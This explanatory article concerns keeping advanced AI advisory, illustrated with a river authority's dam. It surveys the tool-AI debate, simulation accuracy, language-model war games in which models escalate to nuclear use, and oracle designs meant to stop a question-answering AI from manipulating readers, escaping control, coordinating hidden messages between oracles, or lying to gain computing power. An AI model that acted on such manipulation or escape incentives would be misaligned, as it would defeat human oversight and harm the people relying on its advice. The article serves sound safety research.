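# Limiting advanced AI to advice and simulation while people keep the decisions

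## What it means to limit AI to advice and simulation

An advisory limit is a rule that an AI system may inform, simulate or recommend but may not make or carry out a given decision. Plenty of ordinary software already works this way. A route planner, for example, shows a driver three ways home and the driver picks one. The proposal for advanced AI is more demanding, because its supporters want the rule to hold even where the system would probably choose better than the people it advises. They hope to get most of the benefit of a very capable system while people stay in charge of what happens. The rule applies to particular decisions rather than to a whole system, so the same model may be allowed to sort an office's mail but not to spend its money.

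For example, a hypothetical river authority runs a dam above a town, with farmland on the low ground between them. An AI system reads rain gauges, snow surveys and upstream flow meters, and forecasts how much water will enter the reservoir over the next ten days. It simulates different schedules for releasing water and calculates the river level in the town, the area of crops flooded and the water left for irrigation in August under each one. Then it ranks the schedules. A board of five people chooses one, and an operator opens the gates.

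Suppose a storm is coming. Plan A releases water early and is certain to flood ninety hectares of crops. Plan B holds the water back, which spares the crops and protects the summer supply, but carries a 2 percent chance of an emergency release that would flood the town's streets. The AI can provide all of these numbers, but the board still has to decide whether saving the crops and the summer supply is worth a 2 percent chance of flooding the town.

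### Where the line falls

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a job into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. The decision stage includes both drawing up the option set (the list of possible actions put before the person who decides) and choosing from it. An advisory limit has to separate these two tasks, which makes five stages.

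| Stage | At the river authority | Who does it under an advisory limit |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Reading gauges, snow surveys and flow meters | AI |
| Analysis | Forecasting inflow and simulating releases | AI |
| Generating options | Drafting and ranking release plans | AI, with plans added by staff |
| Choosing | Picking a plan | The board |
| Carrying out | Opening the gates | The operator, on the board's order |

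The limit lets AI generate options but not choose among them. An older ten-level scale of automation, which Sheridan devised with William Verplank, divides this range into smaller steps. At its lower levels the computer offers a full set of alternatives, narrows them to a few, or suggests one. At level five it carries out its own suggestion if a person approves, and at level six the person has only a limited time to veto before it goes ahead. A strict advisory limit stops at level four. An AI system that pauses for a click before each action is at level five, because a person still makes the choice but the execution is automated. For the dam, the difference between levels four and five is small if a motor merely raises the gate to the height the board ordered, but large if the software may change the order while carrying it out.

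The authority would break the limit if the AI chose the plan and sent the operator a work order, even if a person still operated the gate. *From Tool to Agent* (2026), a study of workplace AI, found something similar in finance, where the system made the consequential decision and workers had to explain it to customers. The study calls this the "arbiter" role and contrasts it with "assistant" systems in healthcare, which flag anomalies and suggest diagnoses while clinicians keep the final decision, and with "manager" systems, which direct employees' work. Of the three, only the assistant role fits within an advisory limit.

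Even an AI that only assists people changes their work, as Parasuraman and colleagues stressed about automation in general. A board that has taken the top-ranked plan forty times in a row may have stopped reading the others. This tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking is called automation bias. It can leave the board with formal authority (the recognized right to decide) while whoever or whatever produced the ranking has real authority (effective control over what is decided).

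### Predictors, simulators, planners and agents

"Advice" covers systems that work differently. A predictor only answers queries with probabilities or forecasts, such as a 70 percent chance that inflow will peak before Thursday. A simulator takes a possible action as input and models what would follow, such as the river level in town if the gates open two metres tonight. It may also model people and institutions, for instance how many residents would heed an evacuation order. A planner searches through many possible actions, scores each against an objective and reports the best. An agent goes beyond answering questions and takes actions in the world over many steps towards a goal. At the dam, it would move the gates, monitor the river and move them again.

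The step from planner to agent can be very short in code and very long in consequences. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, decline to draw a sharp boundary around agency and instead name four characteristics that increase it:

- underspecification, the degree to which a system can reach a goal without instructions on how to reach it
- directness of impact, the degree to which its actions affect the world with no person in between
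- goal-directedness, the degree to which it behaves as if designed for one quantifiable objective
- long-term planning, the degree to which it makes decisions that depend on one another over time, or predicts far ahead

An advisory limit reduces directness of impact but can leave the other three properties unchanged. The dam's planner may pursue a single objective over a whole season by methods nobody specified, and still count as an adviser because the board controls the gates. A predictor scores low on more of the four properties. So two authorities could both describe their AI as "advisory only" and face quite different risks.

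The label also depends on which part of a system it describes. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) describes a predictor with no agency inside a larger system. The surrounding software, which the paper calls a scaffold, runs searches and looks things up in databases under explicit, audited criteria. Someone could build an agent around the same predictor by connecting its forecasts to the gate motors, and a limit that covered only the model would not prevent this.

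### The tool AI debate and its sequel

Two versions of the proposal appeared in 2012. In *Thinking inside the box*, Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom studied an "Oracle AI", a system that acts on the world only by answering questions. They saw no strong reason for machine intelligence to stop at the human level, and they worried that a system far above it could steer the future towards flawed goals. Restricting the system to answering questions seemed easier than solving that problem in general. After reviewing various methods of control, they concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous.

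*Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012) argues that this picture starts from the wrong kind of system. Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run the charity evaluator GiveWell, was explaining why it would not recommend a research group devoted to the dangers of superintelligent AI. The oracle in those discussions, he wrote, was an agent with its own goals that people were trying to contain in a box. Google Maps, by contrast, scores possible routes and displays the best one, and it has no goals that tricking the driver would serve. In Karnofsky's account, the instructions for an agent and a tool both begin by calculating which action would maximize some parameter, given the existing data. The agent then executes that action, while the tool summarizes the calculation for the user, including the likely results and the other actions that scored well. Programmers can build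 the tool wherever they can separate the calculation from the execution, which he believed was possible with nearly all modern software.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the group under review, replied that the plain-English description left out most of the engineering. A Google Maps for every kind of problem would need to work out what the user wants, model the world well enough to predict results, find good plans without trying every possible one, and explain the best plan to a person. The explanation particularly troubled him. The chess computer Deep Blue can recommend a pawn move, but the recommendation rests on a search tree of billions of positions. A planner might print a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, which no one could verify by reading it. Requiring plans that people can understand replaces this problem with another, because the system must then select explanations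 by their effect on the reader. Scoring that favours good outcomes may rank a useful falsehood above the truth, while scoring that favours accurate predictions gives high marks to self-fulfilling forecasts.

This objection seriously weakens the claim that a tool has no reason to mislead. A planner could go wrong at the step where it follows Karnofsky's "summarize" instruction, and calling the system a tool does not prevent that. But a bad plan still does no harm until someone acts on it. Much of the remaining dispute is about how often the person reading the plan would notice the problem.

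Karnofsky's original post had already answered a different objection some people had raised, that scoring options well may require more information and collecting information is itself an action. He replied that a tool AI takes its data as given, perhaps with a short list of safe ways to fetch more, and otherwise prints a suggestion about what to collect. At the dam, the system could query a flow meter freely, but a trial release to measure how fast the river rises would go to the board because it also releases water. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* has a comparable rule. Its system may use a tool only to reduce error on the question at hand, and the training must not teach the predictor to steer the world through its requests.

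*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) offered a broader alternative to the single powerful agent. K. Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, described advanced AI as a growing collection of services, such as translation, engineering design and the development of further services. Agents would be one product among many, and nobody would need a general-purpose agent to get general capability. Drexler also distinguished tactical decisions from strategic ones, a distinction that suits the dam well. In tactical work such as missile defence and financial trading, the advantage of speed pushes people to hand over control. Strategic decisions leave people time to deliberate, and "if AI systems can make excellent decisions, then they can suggest excellent options". A strategy that people have approved can itself include instant responses. The board could adopt a standing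 order that shuts a gate within seconds of a turbine failure, and still vote on the seasonal plan.

Drexler's argument depends on people being able to recognize an excellent option. He knew this was a weak point, and warned that competition could favour systems whose messages appeal to people for bad reasons.

### Reasons for the limit

People defend the advisory limit for several reasons, which differ in how much they would still apply if AI were perfectly aligned, meaning that it reliably pursued what the people it served wanted.

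The 2012 debate was mostly about one reason for the limit, which is that an AI's goals may be misaligned. Developers do not fully control what a trained system ends up doing, as Chan and colleagues argue against the view that software merely follows its designers' instructions. A system that has learned the wrong objective can flood the town if it controls the gates, but as an adviser it would first have to get its recommendation past five board members and an operator. Perfect alignment would remove this reason for the limit.

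Evidence that an AI's goals are safe would weaken the argument for keeping people in charge to correct errors, but would not remove it. Karnofsky imagined that a hundred of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked the argument that an AI's goals were safe. He still put the chance of a disastrous outcome above 90 percent if its makers then let it reshape the world. That figure is a personal estimate that he doesn't derive, but his reasoning is stronger. Complex plans usually fail without feedback along the way, and a system with the right goal may have a wrong model of the world. An AI running a dam might have the same goals as the dam's board but rely on a ten-year-old survey of the riverbed. If people decide on each release of water separately, they have a chance to notice that the river is running higher than forecast. This is worthwhile only if people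 catch more errors than they introduce, which may change as the systems improve.

Accountability depends less on the quality of the AI. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, argue that when people exercise reasonable control at the critical stage, there is a clear basis for deciding who answers for a failure, and that responsibility blurs when they give up control. They draw on a philosophical account of responsibility that requires the process producing an act to respond to reasons for and against it, and the actor to own that process. Even a perfectly aligned system would occasionally flood somebody's field, and the farmer would still want an answer from a person who could have chosen otherwise. But accountability alone may not require a person to choose every water release. Chan and colleagues note that the law can hold employers liable for negligent hiring when an employee causes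 harm, and a river authority could answer for its AI in a similar way. Accountability does clearly rule out the position of the finance workers in *From Tool to Agent*, who had to explain decisions they had no power to make.

Legitimacy concerns who has the right to impose a loss. Perfect alignment would not settle this, because the town and the farmers want different things, and an AI aligned with the board is not necessarily aligned with either. Liu and Xu argue similarly that because cultures differ over whether self-driving cars should put passengers or pedestrians first in a crash, society should agree on the priority rather than leave it to programmers. But legitimacy does not fully justify an advisory limit either. A legislature could vote to let the AI run the dam, and the farmers would have had their say through their representatives. Legitimacy would then require only that people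 grant the power and can take it back, which is less than an advisory limit requires.

Some people also want to take part for its own sake. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a study of preferences about AI agents in everyday life and work, found that participants weighed the value of doing an activity themselves as well as trust and financial benefit. People would still have this reason to take part if the AI were perfectly aligned, though it applies more to their own work than to flood control.

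None of these grounds supports the same limit on every decision. Liu and Xu would give AI less authority as the risk rises. AI could have full autonomy over data entry and basic customer support, would propose decisions under human supervision in content moderation, and would serve only as support for decisions involving surgical robots or autonomous weapons. Decisions in that last group are reserved decisions, which the rules allow only a person to make, however capable the AI is.

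### Starting from agents

In 2012 Karnofsky could treat the tool as the normal form of software and the agent as something a programmer had to add. As of late 2026, people and companies widely use the leading models as agents, so limiting AI to advice would mean restricting an existing practice. Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026), in *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*, observe that developers currently bury the question of what to delegate in prompts, tool definitions and runtime policies. They propose that teams write down, before building anything, why the job needs an agent rather than something simpler.

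The companies that build the most capable models face the same problem internally. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) is about the gradual transfer of work, review and finally decisions from people to AI agents. It proposes a transparency standard that would show whether these companies treat some decisions as too safety-critical for an agent to authorize, and whether an agent has made such a decision anyway, accidentally or deliberately. Existing classifications of AI research work do not specify which decisions those are, so a company that wanted to adopt an advisory limit today would first have to list them, then withdraw permissions that its agents may already be using.

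## Simulating the consequences of a decision

An organisation that reserves a decision for people can still use AI to simulate the consequences beforehand. This usually takes four steps. At the river authority, staff first set the starting state, including the reservoir level, the depth of snow in the hills and the flow upstream. They then specify an action, such as Plan B, under which the dam holds its water back. The software runs that plan through many possible futures, each with a slightly different storm. Finally, it summarises the spread of results for the board.

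The 2 percent chance of flooding under Plan B could come from counting 20 emergency releases in 1,000 simulated storms. With that many runs, the estimate has a margin of about 0.9 percentage points either way, and four times as many would halve it. But the margin covers only the randomness that the designers built into the model. *Agency in the Age of AI* (Swarup, 2025) distinguishes this randomness from uncertainty about the model and its data, which the usual methods for simulated societies tend to leave out. If the riverbed survey is ten years old, all 1,000 runs share its errors, and a million more runs would make the board more confident in the estimate without correcting those errors.

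### Physical systems

The reservoir is the easiest part to simulate. Tomorrow's storage equals today's storage plus inflow, minus releases and evaporation, and this water balance holds even for a release schedule that nobody has tried. Inflow is harder to simulate. A model trained only on past records of rain and river flow may forecast ordinary storms very well and still fail on a storm larger than any in the record, because its training data doesn't constrain its predictions there. An authority can use a learned model for the inflow and the water balance for everything after it, but errors in the inflow forecast will still carry through to the result.

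### Simulated populations

The water balance cannot show how many residents would leave if the authority told them to. Researchers have begun to study questions like this by using language models to simulate people. In the simplest version, the model receives a short description of a person, with details such as age, education and politics, and answers as that person might. Repeating this for thousands of descriptions produces a simulated population. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026), which uses simulated adults to evaluate Canada's national AI strategy, lists earlier applications to vaccine hesitancy and to a universal basic income in a society of more than 10,000 agents.

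The best-known test of the method, reported in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), simulated real people. An AI voice interviewer held two-hour interviews with 1,052 American adults, who also completed surveys and behavioural experiments. A language model then used each person's record to predict answers that the record did not contain. The 2024 version became known for its finding, repeated in Stanford HAI's *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents*, that the simulations matched people's survey answers 85 percent as accurately as the people matched their own answers when they retook the survey. A November 2026 revision gives the underlying accuracy on the General Social Survey, a long-running American opinion survey.

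| Basis for the prediction | Answers matched |
|---|---|
| Demographic description | 60.4% |
| Survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers, two weeks apart | 79.5% |

The last row is a practical ceiling because people do not always answer the same question the same way twice. Using interviews and surveys together closed about 65 percent of the gap between the accuracy achieved with a demographic description and that ceiling. They did not improve predictions of choices in economic games with real incentives, where the simulated people remained too rational. This matters for the dam because leaving home in a storm is a hardship, and people may not do what they would say in a survey.

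High accuracy can also come from knowing the question rather than the person. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, divide each answer into four parts:

answer = average answer to the question + the person's general tendency + the person's particular view on that question + noise

A farmer may trust the authorities more than her neighbours do and still refuse to leave her cattle. Her trust is an example of the second part, and her refusal is an example of the third, a person's particular view on a particular question. In a dataset where people answered the same questions twice, 61.2 percent of the variation around the average answers was stable, and most of that stable variation came from these particular views. The language model recovered about a tenth of the variation that came from them. Across four datasets, predicting that each person would give the average of the other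 participants' answers was more accurate than the model's individual predictions, by 1.1 to 2.9 points on a 100-point scale.

That comparison somewhat understates the simulation's usefulness, because nobody can compute the average human answer to a question before people have been asked it. The model's averages followed the human ones fairly closely, with a correlation of 0.77 in one dataset, and it captured much more about individuals on questions about support for policies than on other topics. The board mostly needs a total, so it may not need to know what each resident will do.

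But a predicted total can be wrong when the simulated people are too alike. In three of the four datasets, the model's answers typically had between 49 and 63 percent of the human spread. Suppose the town has 10,000 residents, and their willingness to leave follows a bell curve with an average of 70 and a standard deviation of 20. If everyone below 40 stays, about 670 people stay. A simulated population with the same average but only 60 percent of the spread would predict about 60, so the authority would send far too few boats.

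Training the model further on human answers can widen the spread of its answers without making the simulated individuals more accurate. In one dataset that Ahn and colleagues examined, this training raised the spread from 63 to 93 percent of the human level, but the model became less accurate at predicting which people held which views. A simulated population with this flaw might have the right number of people staying behind but put them in the wrong streets.

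Newer systems do better than simple statistical models, at least on surveys. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports that a purpose-built model predicted the direction of differences between groups correctly 84.3 percent of the time, against 76.8 percent for a statistical model based on demographics. On unseen questions from surveys that resembled its training data, about 4.5 percent of its predicted answers would have to move to another option to match the real distribution, compared with 5.6 percent if the national figure were used instead. On entirely new questions, its error was 4.7 percent, while two general commercial models had errors of 3.7 and 3.3 percent. These errors are small, but all of the tests compare survey answers with survey answers, so they offer little evidence about how a town would behave during a flood at night.

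### Simulated crises and war games

Governments have long used war games to inform weapons purchases, military campaigns and foreign policy. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024) cites Brewer and Blair's 1979 warning that computer simulations of crisis decisions might mislead policymakers because they could not capture the complexity of real crises. According to *Human vs. Machine* (2024), early American attempts to replace human players with computer models produced more "rational" play and more nuclear use.

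In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues put five language models in charge of simulated nations. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran 21 games in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. On each turn, the two models in each game assessed the situation and forecast the opponent's move. Each then chose a public signal and a private action, which could differ. The 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war only once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice only because the simulation randomly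 made some moves more extreme. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

GPT-5.2 seemed to become far more aggressive under time limits. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. Payne cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios, since each scenario had its own time limit or none. Still, an analyst who had run only the open-ended games would have described GPT-5.2 as passive.

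*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) reports a different result in a simulated border dispute between two nuclear-armed states. The AI players avoided war when they set their own agendas, even after the designers gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons. When the designers then told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons. League and Dawson suspect that escalation depends more on the objectives in the game than on the model's disposition. The cause remains uncertain because they ran each version only a few times and, unlike Payne, let the players write their own moves instead of picking from a menu. But if they are right, whoever writes the players' instructions may largely determine the result.

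A much larger study shows how misleading a single run can be. For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) wrote 151 scenarios and turned them into 9,514 prompts by changing the deciding country and the sentences that framed the crisis. Eight models answered each multiple-choice prompt five times. In the scenarios about escalation, the models chose to use nuclear weapons in under 2 percent of answers, but chose either to threaten or to use them in 8 to 23 percent, depending on the model. Models gave the same answer all five times on only 43 percent of these prompts. On 24 percent, the same model picked a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

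The country being advised mattered more than the framing. Models picked a nuclear option in 31 percent of answers when they advised North Korea and 10 percent when they advised the United States, while sentences about an existential threat and a possible nuclear strike moved the rate by at most about 8 percentage points. Some of the difference between countries may be realistic, since some states do threaten early nuclear use. A difference that comes from translation is harder to defend. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) varies only the language of the prompt in a game between two invented countries. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary, some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

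Repeating a simulation can show that a model's answers are unstable, but it won't reveal a mistake the model makes every time. Gemini was the most consistent model in the benchmark's escalation scenarios, and it also chose to use nuclear weapons most often. These studies tested models older than the best ones of late 2026, so the exact rates may be out of date, but people still need to repeat runs and vary the wording.

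Matlin (2026), in *Position*, concludes that no war game based on language models should inform planning or policy without a safety case that others can audit. Part of the problem is that a model may play both the actors and the referee, so its text determines both what a general attempts and whether the attempt succeeds. For now, Matlin would use open-ended games only to stress-test AI systems that influence decisions. This strict rule excludes a modest use that seems defensible, which is to identify dangers that planners had overlooked and can then investigate by other means. The case against using such games to estimate probabilities is much stronger.

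### A simulated panel of experts

*Agentic World Analysis (AWA)* (Zeng, Voinov and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that simulates a panel of experts instead of a whole society. The user enters a problem, a region and a time horizon. One AI agent collects papers and news, and another creates the stakeholders and the experts. The stakeholders argue until they reach a decision. Each expert then analyses the decision's effects over the next few years, using existing models where needed. Another agent combines these analyses into alternative scenarios that differ in how one major uncertainty turns out. One scenario, chosen by the user or at random, becomes the starting state for the next round.

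Zeng and colleagues tried this on the Dutch nitrogen crisis, in which emissions from farming exceed European limits. They simulated three five-year rounds from 2026 to 2041. In the first round, the random draw selected a future where few people accepted the government's policies, and farmers sabotaged the monitoring equipment. In the second, it selected one where monitoring recovered, and the conflict eased. The researchers later went back to that point and simulated the other branch, in which the European Commission fined the Netherlands billions of euros and farmers became more radical.

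Both paths ended in a fairly stable situation in 2041. But two branches in each of three rounds make eight possible paths, and the branches that nobody followed included a total collapse of governance and irreversible loss of biodiversity. A minister who saw only the two followed paths might conclude that the crisis would settle down either way. The researchers used a second AI model to evaluate the results, and its evaluation included this point about the unfollowed branches and a warning against treating a coherent story as a reliable prediction.

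For a real analysis, Zeng and colleagues would generate many paths, group similar ones, sample from each group and have human experts review the sample. They would give extra weight to the worst cases where the decision requires it. This would make the selection much less arbitrary, but the share of paths that end well still would not be the probability of a good outcome. If 70 of 100 paths end well, that count depends on which uncertainties the agents included, and nobody knows whether the paths are equally likely.

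### Checking against known outcomes

The most direct way to check the model is to have it predict something that has already happened, using only what people knew beforehand. The river authority could take 200 past storms, give the model the forecasts available before each one and compare its predictions with the measured flow. If the model's 90 percent ranges contain the real peak in about 180 storms, the ranges are about the right width. If they contain it in only 130, the ranges are too narrow and the board should not trust the 2 percent figure.

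A score also needs something to compare it with. The two-week retest in the study by Park and colleagues shows how accurate a prediction could reasonably be, and the average answer shows how accurate one can be without any knowledge of the person. Researchers often omit that second comparison. Ahn and colleagues reviewed 52 empirical papers that used simulated respondents and found that 35 had checked only averages. Six compared predictions with individuals' answers across several questions, but none of those reported how accurate the average answer would have been.

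Language models are also hard to test on past decisions, because their training data may include the outcome. In a fair test on the nitrogen crisis, the model would predict 2020 to 2026 using only what people knew in 2019, but Zeng and colleagues point out that no one can guarantee that later knowledge is absent from the training data. Keeping it out would mean controlling everything the model trains on, which is expensive. The authority can avoid this problem by recording predictions now and scoring them later. That works well for a ten-day inflow forecast but badly for a fifteen-year policy. People may also change their behaviour in response to a published forecast.

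An imaginary crisis has no real outcome to check a simulation against, so the closest substitute is to have people play the same game. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) does this with four crisis simulations, giving MBA participants and six models the same briefings and options. It compares how often they choose the same action and how severe their choices are. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), which covers 3,604 simulated games about a crisis over Greenland, doesn't include a human comparison but names one as the strongest next step. Even a close match would show only that models resemble business students in a game, and a head of government in a real crisis may act differently.

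The list of options needs checking too. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of their questions, models chose it in 14 of 24 answers about arms control. All 14 answers proposed cooperating under certain conditions, an option missing from the original questions, which offered only cooperating or not cooperating.

After the storm, the authority learns what happened under the plan it chose, but no amount of historical data can show what would have happened under the other one. This is a small problem when simulating water, because the same physical laws apply to both plans. To compare how people would respond, the authority would need an experiment, such as sending two versions of a warning to randomly selected households during a drill. Opponents are even harder to simulate because, as Swarup notes, people in competitive settings may act to make themselves less predictable.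 A simulation that accurately predicted a rival's past behaviour may therefore become less accurate.

### Who sets the goals

Suppose a simulator passed all of these tests and predicted floods and evacuations better than any hydrologist or sociologist. Zeng and colleagues end by asking whether human experts would still be needed and, if not, who would set the goals and choose the scenarios. Part of the answer is clear, since even with a perfect forecast the board would still have to weigh the crops against the risk to the town.

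But goals also shape a simulation before anyone chooses a plan, through settings that look technical but are choices about what matters. In the nitrogen case, the program selected the critical stakeholders. It included a farmers' representative, a European official, an environmental scientist, a media editor and a minister, but nobody to represent consumers or taxpayers. These simulated stakeholders also drafted the policies. At the dam, a simulation that ends in September leaves out the fish that fail to return in spring, and one that counts only property damage leaves out farm workers who lose a season's wages.

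The board can keep those choices by deciding, before it sees any results, whose losses to count, how far ahead to look and which bad outcomes the simulation must explore. It can do this without forecasting better than the simulator, but it needs someone who understands the simulator well enough to know what a setting leaves out and which extra runs to order. The authority may lose that knowledge if it stops employing hydrologists because the machine does their job better.

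## Predictors trained to have no stake in the outcome

A published forecast can change the outcome it describes. Suppose a regulator asks an AI system how likely customers are to rush to withdraw their savings from a bank this month. If the system announces a 10 percent chance, most people stay calm and the chance of a run is 10 percent. If it announces 99 percent, people queue outside the branches and the chance is 99 percent. Either forecast would be accurate if published, so requiring accuracy does not determine which one the system should publish.

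The usual way of scoring forecasts settles it badly. Squared error takes the difference between the forecast and the result, counting a run as 1 and no run as 0, and squares it. For a forecast q and a true chance p, the expected error is

(q − p)² + p(1 − p)

Rain does not depend on the forecast, so a system that predicts rain can reduce only the first term, and it does best by reporting its honest estimate. At the bank, the forecast also affects p. Each forecast matches the probability it produces, so the first term is zero in both cases. The second term is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for the calm forecast and 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099 for the alarming one, about a ninth as much. A system that had learned to minimize this error, and could work out the effect of its answer, would cause the run. It would do so even with no interest in banks, because the expected error is lower for an almost certain run than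 for one with a 10% chance.

The incentive is broader if the reward also covers later forecasts. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio argued that a system rewarded for the accuracy of all its future predictions could lie today to get more computing power or to make the world easier to predict.

### Being predicted changes what people do

People may change their behaviour because they believe a machine has predicted it. Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, tested this on 1,305 people with a version of Newcomb's paradox, a puzzle from philosophy. Box A always held $1, and Box B held either $3 or nothing. Participants could take both boxes or only Box B. The researchers told them that an AI had already predicted their choice, and that Box B held the $3 only if the AI had predicted they would take it alone.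 Their choice could not change the contents, so taking both boxes always paid $1 more than taking only Box B.

Even so, 41 percent of participants in the first study gave up the dollar, compared with 26 percent when a random wheel decided what was in Box B. In a larger study, the figures were 42 to 45 percent with the AI and about 15 percent with a random process. Across both studies, the odds of giving up the dollar were 3.39 times as high with the AI. Participants knew of no track record for the AI, and it did not actually make any predictions.

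Predictions from human experts had a larger effect. In written scenarios about a job interview, a mobile data coupon and a freelance job, people made the equivalent choice 10.6 percent of the time with no prediction, 26.7 percent with an AI prediction and 36.6 percent with a human expert's prediction. These choices were hypothetical, but they suggest that the effect comes from believing in someone's ability to predict, and that people extend this belief to machines.

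In the last study, participants played five rounds and saw the AI's prediction after each one. It always predicted both boxes for half of them and Box B alone for the rest. Its overall accuracy rose from 50.7 to 59.2 percent, although it never changed a prediction. Some of that rise came from ordinary learning by the participants, since those who kept finding Box B empty had good reason to take the dollar too. But anyone who saw only the accuracy figures would have thought the AI was improving.

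Participants in these studies never saw a prediction before they chose, so hiding a forecast may not remove all of its influence if people know it exists.

### Hiding the answer or shortening it

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes two designs for an oracle, the question-answering AI of the 2012 debate. It deliberately assumes the worst case, in which the oracle is a very intelligent agent that would gain the most reward by escaping human control, and at least one of its possible answers would lead people to release it.

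The counterfactual oracle earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer. Before each question, the designers set a small probability of an "erasure". If an erasure happens, an automatic system hides the answer, waits for the real outcome and scores the answer against it. Otherwise the designers switch the oracle off with no reward, and only then read what it wrote. The reward is

R = I_E × S(F, o)

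Here F is the quantity in question, o is the oracle's answer, and I_E is 1 if an erasure happens and 0 if it doesn't. S is a proper scoring rule, which is highest on average when the answer equals the expected value of F. An answer that people read gets zero reward whatever it says, so the oracle can't increase its reward by manipulating them. It does best by reporting the value of F it would expect if nobody saw the answer. In the bank example, that is the chance of a run if no forecast is published.

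Armstrong and O'Rourke tried this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. When the public saw a prediction, the company made 70 percent of the profit it would otherwise have made, plus 60 percent of the predicted figure. A company that would have earned 6 with no forecast therefore earned 7.8 after a forecast of 6. A published forecast of 10.5 would have come true, but the network was not trained to find it. The network's error fell to zero when its predictions were erased and stayed well above zero when the public saw them.

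The main drawback of this design is that the oracle predicts what would happen if nobody received its answer. That works for the flow into a reservoir, because forecasts don't affect the rain, but it works less well for an evacuation. If the river authority asks how many people will be in the low streets on Thursday night, the oracle predicts how many would be there if the authority had received no answer. The authority can use that as a warning, but it also needs to know how many people will remain after it acts.

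The erasures also have drawbacks. Someone must specify each question so exactly that software can check the answer. An oracle can usefully predict whether a medical treatment will work only if doctors test the treatment when an erasure hides the answer. Nobody may ask another oracle the same question after an erasure, because the first oracle could anticipate this and predict a world in which people read the second oracle's answer. The oracle also learns slowly. If an authority asked one question a day and hid 1 percent of the answers, the oracle would get feedback three or four times a year.

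The low-bandwidth oracle can only choose from a short list of answers that people consider safe, at the extreme just yes or no. People read every answer, so they can use it for questions that software could not score. To find the most promising research project, for example, a funder could pay for the oracle's choice and a randomly picked project, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out. The reward must cover one answer at a time, because a series of harmless answers could add up to a harmful message. Using two oracles creates a similar risk. If each can choose from 32 messages, together they can send any of 1,024 combinations, which nobody has checked.

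An oracle restricted in this way cannot propose a release plan that the dam's staff did not think of. Its predictions can also still be self-fulfilling, since a one-word "yes" may be enough to start a bank run. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend asking only questions whose best answer stays the same once people hear it, which excludes the regulator's question about the bank.

### Scientist AI: learning from claims without believing them

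Both of those designs leave the oracle's ambitions in place and remove its opportunities to act on them. LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, is trying to train a predictor that never develops such ambitions. Bengio launched LawZero in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* The design is called Scientist AI, and the fullest account of it is the July 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. "Disinterested" means the training gives the predictor no stake in the effects of its answers.

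Bengio and colleagues trace the danger to how companies train current language models. The models first learn to imitate human writing, which is full of people pursuing goals, protecting themselves and deceiving each other. Further training rewards answers for their effect on the people who rate them. Both steps could give the models goals that nobody specified.

Scientist AI starts from much the same text but labels it differently. It labels direct measurements, the results of computations and proven statements as facts, and almost everything else as a record that a particular source said something at a particular time. At the dam, a gauge reading of 4.2 metres would be a fact. A farmer's letter saying that the river has risen because silt has built up on its bed would become "this farmer wrote this on 3 March", which is true even if the farmer is wrong about the silt.

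The predictor then has to explain the records. Whenever it explains why someone made a claim, the training also makes it estimate the probability that the claim is true. Suppose it starts with a 10 percent probability that the bed has silted up, and such a letter is four times as likely if it has. The letter raises the probability to about 31 percent. A second letter copied from the first should add very little, because the copying already explains it. The predictor could therefore learn from a million people who repeat a false belief without adopting the belief.

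Probability theory gives an exact target for this kind of reasoning, called the Bayesian posterior:

P_n(y | x) = P_0(y | x, D_n)

The left side is the posterior, the probability of a statement y in context x. P_0 is the starting probabilities, which favour simpler explanations, and D_n is a fixed set of n training records. Nobody can compute the posterior exactly for questions about the whole world, so a neural network, Q, approximates it. The training loss measures Q's total disagreement with the posterior and is zero only when the two match. Another trained component, the Explainer, proposes statements that might account for the evidence, such as a landslide upstream or a faulty gauge. Q estimates how likely each statement is, and the system can average over several sets of explanations and show them to the user.

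Bengio and colleagues call a predictor "honest" if it reports its estimate of this probability regardless of the effect of doing so. An honest predictor can still be mistaken, for instance when its data are out of date.

### Training that ignores consequences

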